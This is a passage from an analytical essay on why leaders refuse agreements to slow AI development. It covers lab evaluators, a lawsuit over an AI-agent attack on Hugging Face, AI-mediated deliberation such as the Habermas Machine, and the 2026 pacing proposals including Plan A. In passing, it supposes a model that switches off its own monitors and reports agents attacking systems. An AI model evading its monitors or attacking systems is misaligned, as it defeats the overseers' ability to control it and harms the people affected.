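| Conversations with staff | Employees can share information much as they would with a colleague | OpenAI chooses which employees take part |
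| Redactions | Narrow categories that the company defined in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Evaluators' right of reply | They can say publicly whether a redaction was justified | They can explain how a redaction affects their conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a model has been switching off its monitors. If OpenAI won't confirm this and the logs are incomplete, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour but leaves the company with considerable control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

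NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the programme gives much more restricted access than Altman had promised. Thezvi agrees that it falls short, but welcomes the choice of four credible organisations and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. OpenAI presented the assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, which is a lower standard than Altman's pledge. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will publish its findings, but its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. Work aimed at them may make models safer, but it does less to inform regulators or rival companies.

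Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also points to METR's small staff and to its social ties with people at AI companies, which METR itself has disclosed. The terms Anthropic published a month later let METR publish without the company's approval, which answers part of his criticism but not his point about authority. Anthropic chose METR and has no legal duty to keep it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

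Evaluators can nevertheless make recklessness riskier for leaders. If METR published a damning report, or if Anthropic ended METR's access after a dispute, customers, investors and legislators would notice. In the example, a report increases r, the extra risk to a chief executive who refuses to slow down. The size of the increase depends on whether anyone who can punish him reads the report and cares. An evaluator's report might also help a rival trust a pause by confirming that training has stopped, but not every evaluator has the access needed to confirm this. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one Anthropic risk report, still needs the company's approval to publish.

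### What a court can order

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that poorly secured testing created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits from the risky ones. No evaluator can impose such an order. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

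The court could compel OpenAI to act, which makes the suit a stronger check than the accord. But Bonta first has to win, and he could sue only after the attack had happened. He is also relying on general laws against nuisance and unfair business practices, which don't specify when a company should stop training a model.

Other proposals would regulate the inspectors. As introduced in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have required auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency, which would collect complaints about them. This addresses Gyges's worry about auditors who are too close to their clients. SB 813, introduced the same year, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. That defence gives companies a reason to accept inspection, but it also weakens the threat of lawsuits, which makes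 chief executives feel the cost of an accident. Neither bill, as introduced, would have let an auditor halt a training run.

Even a complete victory for Bonta would bind only OpenAI. Its competitors could continue as before, so a chief executive who refused one pause because he expected rivals to cheat would have the same reason to refuse the next.

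## AI-assisted public deliberation

A leader who expects to be overthrown for compromising demands more, and fear of voters can have the same effect. Suppose A's leader values his office at 0.5 and thinks that signing a deal would make him 50 percentage points more likely to lose it than fighting would. This raises the least he will accept from 0.5 to 0.75, so he refuses B's offer of 0.7. Closer scrutiny won't change his mind, since he has nothing to hide. He needs a reason to believe that his voters would accept the deal.

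Public deliberation could give him one. Citizens who disagree about the dispute talk it through and find terms that most of them accept. The leader then learns that the compromise is less unpopular than he thought, or at least can point to ordinary people who recommended it. Either way, signing is less risky for him. If he now estimates the extra risk at 40 points instead of 50, he demands 0.7 and the talks succeed. Deliberation might also win over citizens who themselves resent any concession.

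Citizens' assemblies already carry out public deliberation without AI. Organisers choose 12 to 250 residents by lot, experts brief them, and the members discuss the issue and vote on recommendations. They are expensive, slow and small, but AI might make them cheaper and larger.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the best-known AI system for public deliberation, the Habermas Machine. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five. The machine mediates by communicating with each participant privately, so participants never debate with one another.

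1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements on the group's behalf.
3. A smaller model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the 16.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats the drafting and the simulated vote to produce several winners.
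5. The participants rank the winners themselves, and the same rule picks the group's favourite.
6. Each person privately writes a criticism of the favourite.
7. The machine drafts and selects new statements in the light of the criticisms. The participants rank these too, then choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

A round takes about 15 minutes. The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the statements two at a time, and a statement that beats every other one wins. It also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters because a language model often drafts the same idea several times. In a follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and other researchers attribute most of the statements' popularity to the simulated election.

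### Agreement in groups of five

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words versus 105, but the preference held after correcting for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions. A professional mediator might have done better than a randomly chosen group member.

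Participants chose the statement revised after criticism over the original 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether people simply liked whatever came last, the researchers compared revisions that used the criticisms with revisions that ignored them. The groups ranked the revisions that used the criticisms higher.

The agreement score is the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a unanimous group scores 100. After three rounds of mediation, the score had risen by about eight points on average. If one person switches sides in a group split three to two, making it four to one, the score rises from 20 to 60. The average gain is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge.

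In an exploratory analysis, group members converged to a similar degree whether the group preferred the human mediator's statement or the machine's. Mediation may therefore reduce division whoever does it. The machine's advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds, while a person needs several minutes.

A mediator could also produce agreement by ignoring the minority. Tessler and colleagues estimated how much weight the statements gave to each side's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions received a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Opinion still moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

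The researchers then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the British population. It met for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions, and division fell here too. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for an easier asylum policy rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Of the nine subjects, Brexit most resembles the disputes in which leaders refuse to compromise, so the machine was least effective on the kind of dispute where a negotiator would most need help. The assembly heard no experts and the machine can't check facts, so a misinformed group could agree on a misinformed statement.

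Endorsing a statement is also easier than accepting a deal. In the follow-up essay, common ground can mean claims that people accept for the sake of discussion without believing them, or a list of what the group agrees and disagrees about. Citizens of two countries might all endorse the sentence "We want peace on the border but disagree about who should hold the town", but a leader who has to decide about the town would learn little from it.

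### Criticisms and trials since 2024

The virtual assembly reproduced the main result, but the same team ran it, and no independent group seems to have repeated the experiment. Several scholars have questioned what the experiment showed. Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, a letter to *Science*, suggest that participants trusted the machine partly because it seemed objective. Participants knew an algorithm had written the statements, but they may have misunderstood how much its designers had decided for them.

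People who have only heard about such systems are more suspicious of them than participants are. Researchers described identical deliberation tasks to a representative sample of 1,850 Germans and varied whether an AI or a person would run them. Respondents were less willing to take part in the AI version and expected it to be worse. So when a leader cites an AI-mediated agreement, the public may trust it less than the participants did.

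Other critics object to the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises their arguments. Volpe points out that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that every part of such a system, including the voting rule, reflects a view of what deliberation is for.

To illustrate her point, suppose the machine drafts three statements for a group of five. Three members rank X first, Y second and Z third, and the other two rank them in the opposite order. X beats each of the others by three votes to two, so the Schulze method picks X, even though two people like it least. A rule that protected the least satisfied member would pick Y, which nobody puts last. A rule of that kind was tested in an earlier version of the system. Y may be the better choice for a leader who wants terms that nobody will riot over.

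The predicted rankings can also be unfair. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. If the model gets their preferences wrong, it effectively miscounts their votes.

Field trials have mostly tested simpler uses of AI. *AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* (Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby, 2026) compares two meetings in April 2026 at which residents of Ravensthorpe, in the Kirklees district of northern England, proposed local climate measures. The first had 14 participants and no AI. The second, a week later, had 15 participants, who could question a chatbot supplied with local climate documents. Two council officers and a researcher, who did not know which meeting had produced each proposal, gave the AI group's proposals scores about 37% higher on average,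 or 1.6 to 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. Both groups produced some good proposals, but the AI group produced hardly any very poor ones. It also wrote fewer proposals, 18 compared with 24, because consulting the chatbot took time.

Because the trial held only one meeting of each kind, differences between the participants may explain the results just as well as the software does. The chatbot also made mistakes, such as calling Ravensthorpe a suburb and then a rural area in the same answer. Some members of the AI group rated their own knowledge of climate change lower at the end of the day than before, and the facilitators worried that people would stop trusting their own experience. The trial measured the quality of the proposals, which is weak evidence of whether AI helps opponents agree.

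One-on-one conversations with a chatbot may not reduce political division. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared them with deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens discusses an issue together. The polls had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, but the chatbot conversations, which lasted ten minutes on average, showed no sign of doing so. Longer conversations might have had more effect, though participants still would not have heard from their opponents.

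Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine only on groups of up to five, though they think a newer model could handle the opinions of hundreds. Participants would still have to read, write and return as the discussion moved on, which limits how many can take part. *Habermolt*, a 2026 proposal, would remove that limit by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would be much less useful to a leader nervous about a compromise, who wants to know how voters react after thinking about it, because the voters themselves would not have done so.

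If AI writes a group's statement, its members could also get less practice in working through disagreements together. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue that this practice is one of the most valuable things assemblies give citizens. Someone who has worked through one disagreement this way may find the next compromise easier to accept.

### From citizens to the people in power

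Even if AI helps citizens to agree, their leader still has to act on the agreement, and governments often don't. The most detailed figures come from France, where President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on the proposals of the Citizens' Convention for the Climate "unfiltered". *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that the government had implemented 20% of the recommendations and another 51% in modified form. The advocacy group European Alternatives counted only 15 proposals, fewer than 10%, as effectively implemented when the climate law went through parliament in 2021.

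The two counts differ partly because one covers a single law and the other covers longer-term effects, including measures that the government altered. How much an altered measure should count depends on what the government removed. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed recommendations. The first finding suggests that an assembly would struggle to push a government into limiting AI development, since a limit is a regulation. The second suggests that a chatbot like the one in Kirklees could help citizens by making their proposals detailed enough for officials to use.

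Some towns have done much better. According to Bürgerrat's *2025 review*, the Bavarian municipality of Kircheseeon plans to implement almost all of the 73 recommendations from its citizens' jury, and another jury helped Warendorf settle a quarrel over street names. Bürgerrat promotes citizens' assemblies and presents these as good examples, so they don't show what usually happens.

There is no agreed way to measure what assemblies change, and their number is uncertain. The OECD stopped counting in 2023 after recording 716. Pope (2026), in *Why isn't everyone doing this?*, reports on a July webinar whose speakers thought quick policy changes were rare. They thought an assembly has the best chance when the issue is already on the agenda, politicians are willing to act but divided, and a clear recommendation would give them a mandate and some protection.

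Ireland is the classic case of public deliberation helping leaders who were looking for a safe way to act. In 2017 a citizens' assembly recommended loosening the constitutional ban on abortion, an issue that politicians had long considered politically dangerous. About two thirds of voters chose to repeal the ban in a referendum the following year.

A leader who gains from a conflict can avoid holding an assembly, give it a harmless question or ignore its answer. Governments can also cancel an assembly late, as the authorities in Geneva did shortly before a long-planned one was due to begin, according to Swissinfo's *Are citizens’ assemblies on the decline in an era of eroding democracy?* (2026). Public deliberation therefore does little about self-interested leaders and works best on the fearful leader described at the start of this section.

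Even the fearful leader has reason to hesitate, because most of the voters who could remove him did not take part in the deliberation. Pope describes Shelly Kuhl, a member of a 2026 assembly in Lexington, Kentucky, who argued strongly against its main recommendation, higher pay for city council members, and lost. She remained enthusiastic about the process because she had "got to be heard". A leader hopes for this reaction from the losing side of a compromise. But the recommendation was headed for the autumn ballot, where people who had not shared her experience would decide. A review of nearly 70 studies by the participation group People Powered concluded that assemblies reliably increase their members' knowledge and can moderate more extreme views, but these benefits don't automatically reach people outside the assembly.

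Public deliberation may be where AI could most help citizens influence leaders. If thousands of people could deliberate instead of 150, more voters would have weighed the compromise themselves, and more of the rest would know someone who had. Some governments already use AI to handle large numbers of contributions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research organisation, describes how vTaiwan, a participation programme in Taiwan, uses software called Polis to find clusters of agreement among large groups. Engaged California is a newer, similar programme. These programmes inform governments but do not bind them.

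The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* draws on 50 uses of AI in 22 countries and on earlier research. It concludes that AI can make participation cheaper, larger and easier to join but cannot fix the disconnect between participation and decisions. The report attributes this disconnect partly to a lack of political will. In the OECD's 2023 survey, slightly more than a third of people thought their government would change a policy in response to majority opinion, and fewer than a third expected it to adopt a view expressed in a public consultation.

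Governments can help citizens' assemblies influence policy. Smith, in *Ensuring citizens' assemblies land*, observes that assemblies have mattered where authorities prepared to receive the recommendations as carefully as they ran the event. Governments might also promise a public reply by a fixed date, or a vote in parliament, before anyone knows what the assembly will recommend, because such commitments are easier to agree on early.

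In international talks, a citizens' assembly can weaken its own country's bargaining position. If A's citizens announce that they would settle for 0.5, B has little reason to offer 0.7, so A's leader would have a defensible reason not to consult them. Organisers could instead ask citizens about principles, such as whether to accept inspectors, and leave the numbers to the negotiators.

### If leaders no longer need their citizens

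A leader listens to citizens because he needs something from them, such as votes, taxes or work, and AI systems could reduce that need. In 2026 one supporter of AI tools for epistemics and coordination argued that deliberation would do little for people who had lost all their leverage. The writer thought AI could help enormously with deliberation and perhaps overcome an old limitation of democracy, but that in such a world deliberation was not obviously necessary and certainly not sufficient.

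The leader in the previous section who gains 0.25 from refusing a deal settles only if refusing raises his risk of losing office by at least ten percentage points. If citizens can no longer threaten his position, he refuses even when they have all agreed on a compromise and told him so.

A commenter on the argument agreed that deliberation is not sufficient but tentatively suggested that it could do more than claimed. The commenter thought deliberation could protect people and make other efforts more effective. Combined with the leverage people still have, it could also delay further losses, though perhaps not forever.

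Suppose that refusing a deal now adds 20 percentage points to a leader's risk of losing office, that automation reduces this by two points a year, and that he will settle only while the added risk is at least 10 points. He will stop being willing to settle after five years. If citizens agree early on what to defend, such as parliament's right to inspect AI companies, and halve the rate at which they lose leverage, they have ten years. This is a reason to deliberate while leaders still have to listen, but no trial has measured whether deliberation slows that loss.

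The same writer also warned that procedures for deliberation are rarely as neutral as they look. The choice between proportional representation and winner-takes-all elections can favour one party, even though it looks technical. Framing also matters, since an assembly that discusses whether to pause dangerous AI training may reach a different answer from one that discusses whether to let a rival country get ahead. The assembly's membership matters too, because older people may be less willing to wait for medical advances that AI could bring.

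AI mediators raise the same conflict of interest as AI advisers, since Google owns DeepMind and would have a stake in any assembly on limits to AI. Tessler and colleagues tested for bias and found no evidence that the machine's leaning towards one side explained why groups moved in that direction, but none of the nine questions in this test concerned restrictions on AI companies. They have published the system's code, so organisers could partly check for bias by running the same opinions through two voting rules, or through models from different makers, and showing the members every winning statement.

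## The 2026 proposals to slow AI development as a test

Most of the evidence so far comes from wars, experiments with small stakes and invented companies. In the second half of 2026, the heads of AI companies and governments faced real proposals to slow AI development. Several company heads agreed that the industry should slow down, but in early December a binding limit on the pace was still only a proposal. The leaders' publicly stated reasons allow a rough check on which of the five causes of failure was at work.

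### Three ways to slow down

In early July the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, published the first and most detailed proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It is a year-by-year story of how the world could handle the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

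The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to be safe for each even if the other tries to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who helped write the plan, explains how.

1. The governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. This is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them.
2. They find the existing chips. Most sit in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records lead to the rest. The planners expect to locate 98.5% of them.
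3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing.

Both countries then let their companies build better AI up to a shared ceiling, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment. They can't wait forever, because the planners calculate that a project running on the hidden 1.5% of chips would become dangerous after more than a decade, and because arms agreements tend to collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. To discourage either side from leaving, each can destroy the other's new computing capacity, but would lose its own by doing so.

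In their introduction to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) put the cost of the first verification equipment at a few billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% on the price of each new data centre. They also report that the people who wrote the plan see only a 5–20% chance that anything like it will happen.

At the end of July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and called for the ability to slow progress internationally. Thezvi, who reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

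In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to help build its successors, so progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside every leading company, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit their pace, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He did not ask anyone to stop training models, and he wanted the United States to keep its lead.

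### What the leaders answered

*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei within a day. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had argued against slowing down. Sam Altman promised to match only the first of Amodei's three steps. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Under those terms, companies would still race to develop AI internally.

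Two other companies had already shown how much they were willing to slow down. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In September, ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had implied the industry didn't need to slow down together, and had said Meta delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

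President Trump rejected the idea. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column, quotes him calling fear of AI a "hoax" and saying "Whoever wins AI, wins". It also quotes his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that nothing else would matter if China got ahead. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance.

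Later that month, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*). The governments also planned a channel for warning each other about dangerous incidents. For that to work, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*), each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on how bad an incident must be before one notifies the other.

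On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Bessent as saying that the two countries were still setting up the channel and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik is a Russian state agency and a poor guide to American intentions, but the article quotes Bessent directly. The aims he listed did not include a limit on the speed of development.

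At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law that would slow companies in the United States. One provision would bar companies from using a much better model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days after building it. Anthropic would try a 14-day version by itself. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, estimated how long these delays would postpone the full automation of AI research and, later, of nearly all office work.

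| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days' wait, adopted from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days' wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These estimates are the middle values of wide ranges. Postponing one large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. Amodei had hoped for a year or two, so voluntary steps of this size would achieve a small fraction of what he wanted.

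### Matching reasons to causes

Each leader's reason fits one of the five causes best, but none fits only one.

| Who refused or held back | Reason given | Likeliest cause | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | A competitor might be close behind | Distrust | Private gain from staying in the race |
| Zuckerberg | The industry doesn't need to slow down together | Different beliefs about the risk | Private gain, if a limit would fix Meta's place behind the leaders |
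| Trump | Fear of AI is a hoax, and the winner takes everything | Different beliefs about the risk and the prize | Distrust of China, or reluctance to concede any of the lead |
| Global Times | The plan would keep China behind | Nobody had offered terms worth accepting | Reluctance to accept second place |
| Amodei, November | Authoritarian states would build powerful AI first | Distrust | A belief that careful companies can build AI safely |

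The table omits Altman and Musk because they gave no reason for refusing; they agreed to a plan that contained no number. According to The New Indian Express, an endorsement without a specific rate requires no sacrifice. A leader who wants to refuse can therefore agree in principle and wait for somebody else to reject the details.

It is easy to accuse the proposals' backers of seeking private gain, but hard to test the accusation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive proposed the rules. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that costly regulation would protect large companies such as Anthropic from newcomers. But private gain could also explain refusing to slow down, since a company in front profits from racing too. In August, according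 to The New Indian Express, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI telephoned Trump and stopped a plan for the industry to regulate itself, on the grounds that it would entrench the top three laboratories. They stood to gain from refusing, as Anthropic did from proposing, so the prospect of gain doesn't show why either side acted as it did.

The distrust between companies is easier to believe. A company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't, and Amodei says that some forms of coordination would need government support because of legal obstacles. Companies in a single country can at least ask their government to bind them all. The distrust between countries is harder to resolve. The New Indian Express notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 outlawed nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which other countries couldn't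 detect from a distance. From outside, a data centre training a better AI looks the same as one answering users' questions. Plan A tries to solve this problem by counting chips and then putting inspectors inside the buildings.

Even the American fear that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone depends partly on a disputed estimate. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argued in August that US regulation would slow China too, and Kokotajlo says this is because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. Refusing to slow down alone is prudent if he is wrong, but if he is right, it is based on a mistaken estimate that a good forecast might correct.

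In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. The answer would help to separate distrust from other motives, because a leader held back only by distrust should say yes. Thezvi suspects that Amodei would say no, because Amodei also thinks the benefits are too great to postpone and that companies can build AI safely. If so, even perfect inspection wouldn't lead to a pause, though it might lead to the slower pace Amodei has asked for.

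### A small risk or a large prize

Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax may misjudge the risk, and his claim that "Whoever wins AI, wins" may misjudge the benefit of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries racing to build superintelligence and shows how both beliefs matter. Depending on the size of the winner's advantage, the gap between the countries and how bad they think losing control would be, both countries may prefer to pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but each fear that the other will race on. The New Indian Express describes a fourth possibility, in which the leading country pauses and the other sprints to catch up.

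A simpler version with invented numbers gives the idea. Suppose the race has a prize worth W, the leading country would win it with probability 0.7, and an agreed pause is worth 4 to each country. Racing ends in catastrophe with probability r, at a cost of C to each of them. Racing is then worth

(1 − r) × 0.7 × W − r × C

to the leading country. With a prize of 10 and a 15% risk, a survey's median estimate that the paper uses, the leading country prefers the pause once C is above 13. If its president puts the risk at 5%, C has to be above 53. If he accepts the 15% but thinks the prize is worth 20, C again has to be above about 53.

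A president who rates the harm from a catastrophe at 30 would therefore refuse the pause for either reason. A demonstration of how AI agents escape control might change his mind about the risk but not about the prize. To change his mind about the prize, an adviser would have to argue that the winner gains less than he thinks, for instance by showing that the losing country could catch up within months.

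The weaker country in this example wins with probability 0.3, so racing for a prize of 10 is worth at most 2.55 to it. It prefers the agreed pause even if a catastrophe would do it no harm. This is the main reason given in Plan A for expecting China to sign, and one of the plan's critics argued against it directly.

### The argument over Plan A

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a post on LessWrong, objects that Plan A describes at length how the two governments would watch each other's chips and how each could destroy the other's, but says little about how they would settle an ordinary disagreement. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is safe, but American regulators don't. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both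 countries.

Agreements usually exist to prevent this kind of contest. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute procedure so that the stronger country doesn't simply get its way. According to the post, governments probably wouldn't put their economies at each other's mercy without knowing in advance what would happen if someone pressed the button. Any rule that satisfied Washington would probably displease Beijing, and neither would want a third country to have the deciding vote.

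Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better one. He argued that openness about research and the threat of destroyed chips would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise in each dispute. The critic answered that governments would not sign without rules for such disputes. A Chinese leader would be trading the vague danger that AI might escape control for the definite danger that an American president might wreck part of China's economy for some unrelated reason. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect incoming missiles, but no instrument can detect that an AI is about to become uncontrollable, and experts would disagree about it.

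This is a good objection, and it falls under the first cause, that nobody has found the deal. The missing part is a procedure that both governments would accept before they knew which of them it would benefit, and better negotiators could help find one. An AI mediator might draft it, though no court could enforce it.

The second objection is that China may see no need for a deal. The critic puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and isn't sure it will grow. China is ahead in batteries, robots, electricity and much else, so its government may be too confident to believe it is about to lose everything. Kokotajlo granted that this would weaken China's reason to sign but said it would strengthen America's, because the side that is falling behind wants a deal more. That is true if both countries see the same gap, but if each thinks it will win, neither wants a deal.

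The third objection is about privacy. To let inspectors check how companies use their chips, Plan A would give governments access to the data flowing through most of them. The plan exempts some services that delete their users' conversations, but only up to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. A further 100 million would have partial protection, and up to 100 billion would have none, so full privacy would cover about a millionth of the total. Kokotajlo thought surveillance would be worse under the other proposed plans, except for a much stricter ban. He also said Plan A would still work fairly well with a much larger private share and without its ban on advanced open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

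A commenter went further, arguing that any plan that protects the public closely resembles one in which the governments carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and that those governments would prefer the second plan. Kokotajlo replied that a group of governments, some of them democracies, would be far less dangerous than a single dictator, and that no available plan does much better.

Another reader, responding to the project's own announcement, objected that inspecting and controlling large data centres would no longer help if researchers found a way to produce a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Defenders replied that the plan tries to slow the discovery of better methods, and that most such progress requires large amounts of computing. If the defenders are wrong, nobody could verify the agreement for long, even if governments were willing to sign it.

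### What kept a limit off the table

The case provides little evidence about how well anyone negotiates, because the negotiations that would have tested this didn't take place. The American and Chinese governments authorised talks about incidents and testing, and Bessent's account of the dialogue doesn't mention a limit on the speed of AI development. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA. Even a very capable AI delegate would have been limited to the topics it was told to discuss, such as a hotline.

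This is evidence that the willingness of leaders was the binding constraint in 2026, at least for a deal between countries. Plan A indirectly supports that reading, because it explains in detail why China would agree and how inspectors would catch cheating, but simply assumes a wise American president. Astral Codex Ten notes this assumption and adds that the political will for the later stages comes from trustworthy AI forecasters who advise voters and politicians. The most developed proposal for coordination therefore relies on better judgment at two points. In the podcast, Kokotajlo says he now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules, which would need one willing government at the start instead of two.

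The equipment for checking a deal doesn't exist yet, and the planners say it would take a year or two to develop. Until then, it is hard to tell whether a leader's distrust of China is a reason for refusing a deal or an excuse. A working inspection system would cost a few billion dollars and improve the chance of a deal. It would also help show how much of the refusal was due to distrust. If Trump and Xi still refused to discuss a limit after both governments had seen the equipment work, distrust would be a much less convincing explanation.

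The case also doesn't show that tools for better judgment would have changed anyone's mind. Amodei says he changed his because of faster progress and an attack that had already happened. In *ModelTalk*, ChinaTalk's hosts discuss why the Hugging Face attack got the public's attention when years of warnings about extinction had not. If leaders learn mainly from accidents, an accurate forecast may do little until an accident happens, and forecasters might help most by having a plan ready for the week after.

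Six months is also a short time to judge a refusal. The leaders meant their public statements for voters, investors and rivals as much as for each other, and almost nothing is known about Beijing's private reasoning. Several obstacles were present at once, so removing any one of them might have produced no visible change. The main weakness of the case as a test is the lack of a comparison with a similar group of leaders, equally suspicious of one another, who did agree to slow down.

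## How researchers compare the two priorities

Researchers choosing between work on leaders' judgment and work on AI's ability to coordinate have to rely on rough guesses. No negotiator has yet offered leaders a finished agreement to slow AI development, so nobody can measure how often they would refuse one. Most researchers who write about both kinds of work recommend both, and none of the works discussed here ranks one above the other. Researchers disagree about how many people should do the work, whom it should serve, and whether the conflicts at issue are misunderstandings.

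### Three chances multiplied together

An agreement does some good only if the principals authorise it, the negotiators find it and the parties keep it. If a, f and k are the chances of these three things, and the chances are independent, the chance of a kept agreement is

a × f × k.

Suppose, for illustration, that a = 0.2, f = 0.6 and k = 0.7. Their product is 0.084, or about one in twelve. Raising one chance by ten percentage points while leaving the others alone gives these results.

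| Change | Chance of a kept agreement | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| a rises from 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.126 | 0.042 |
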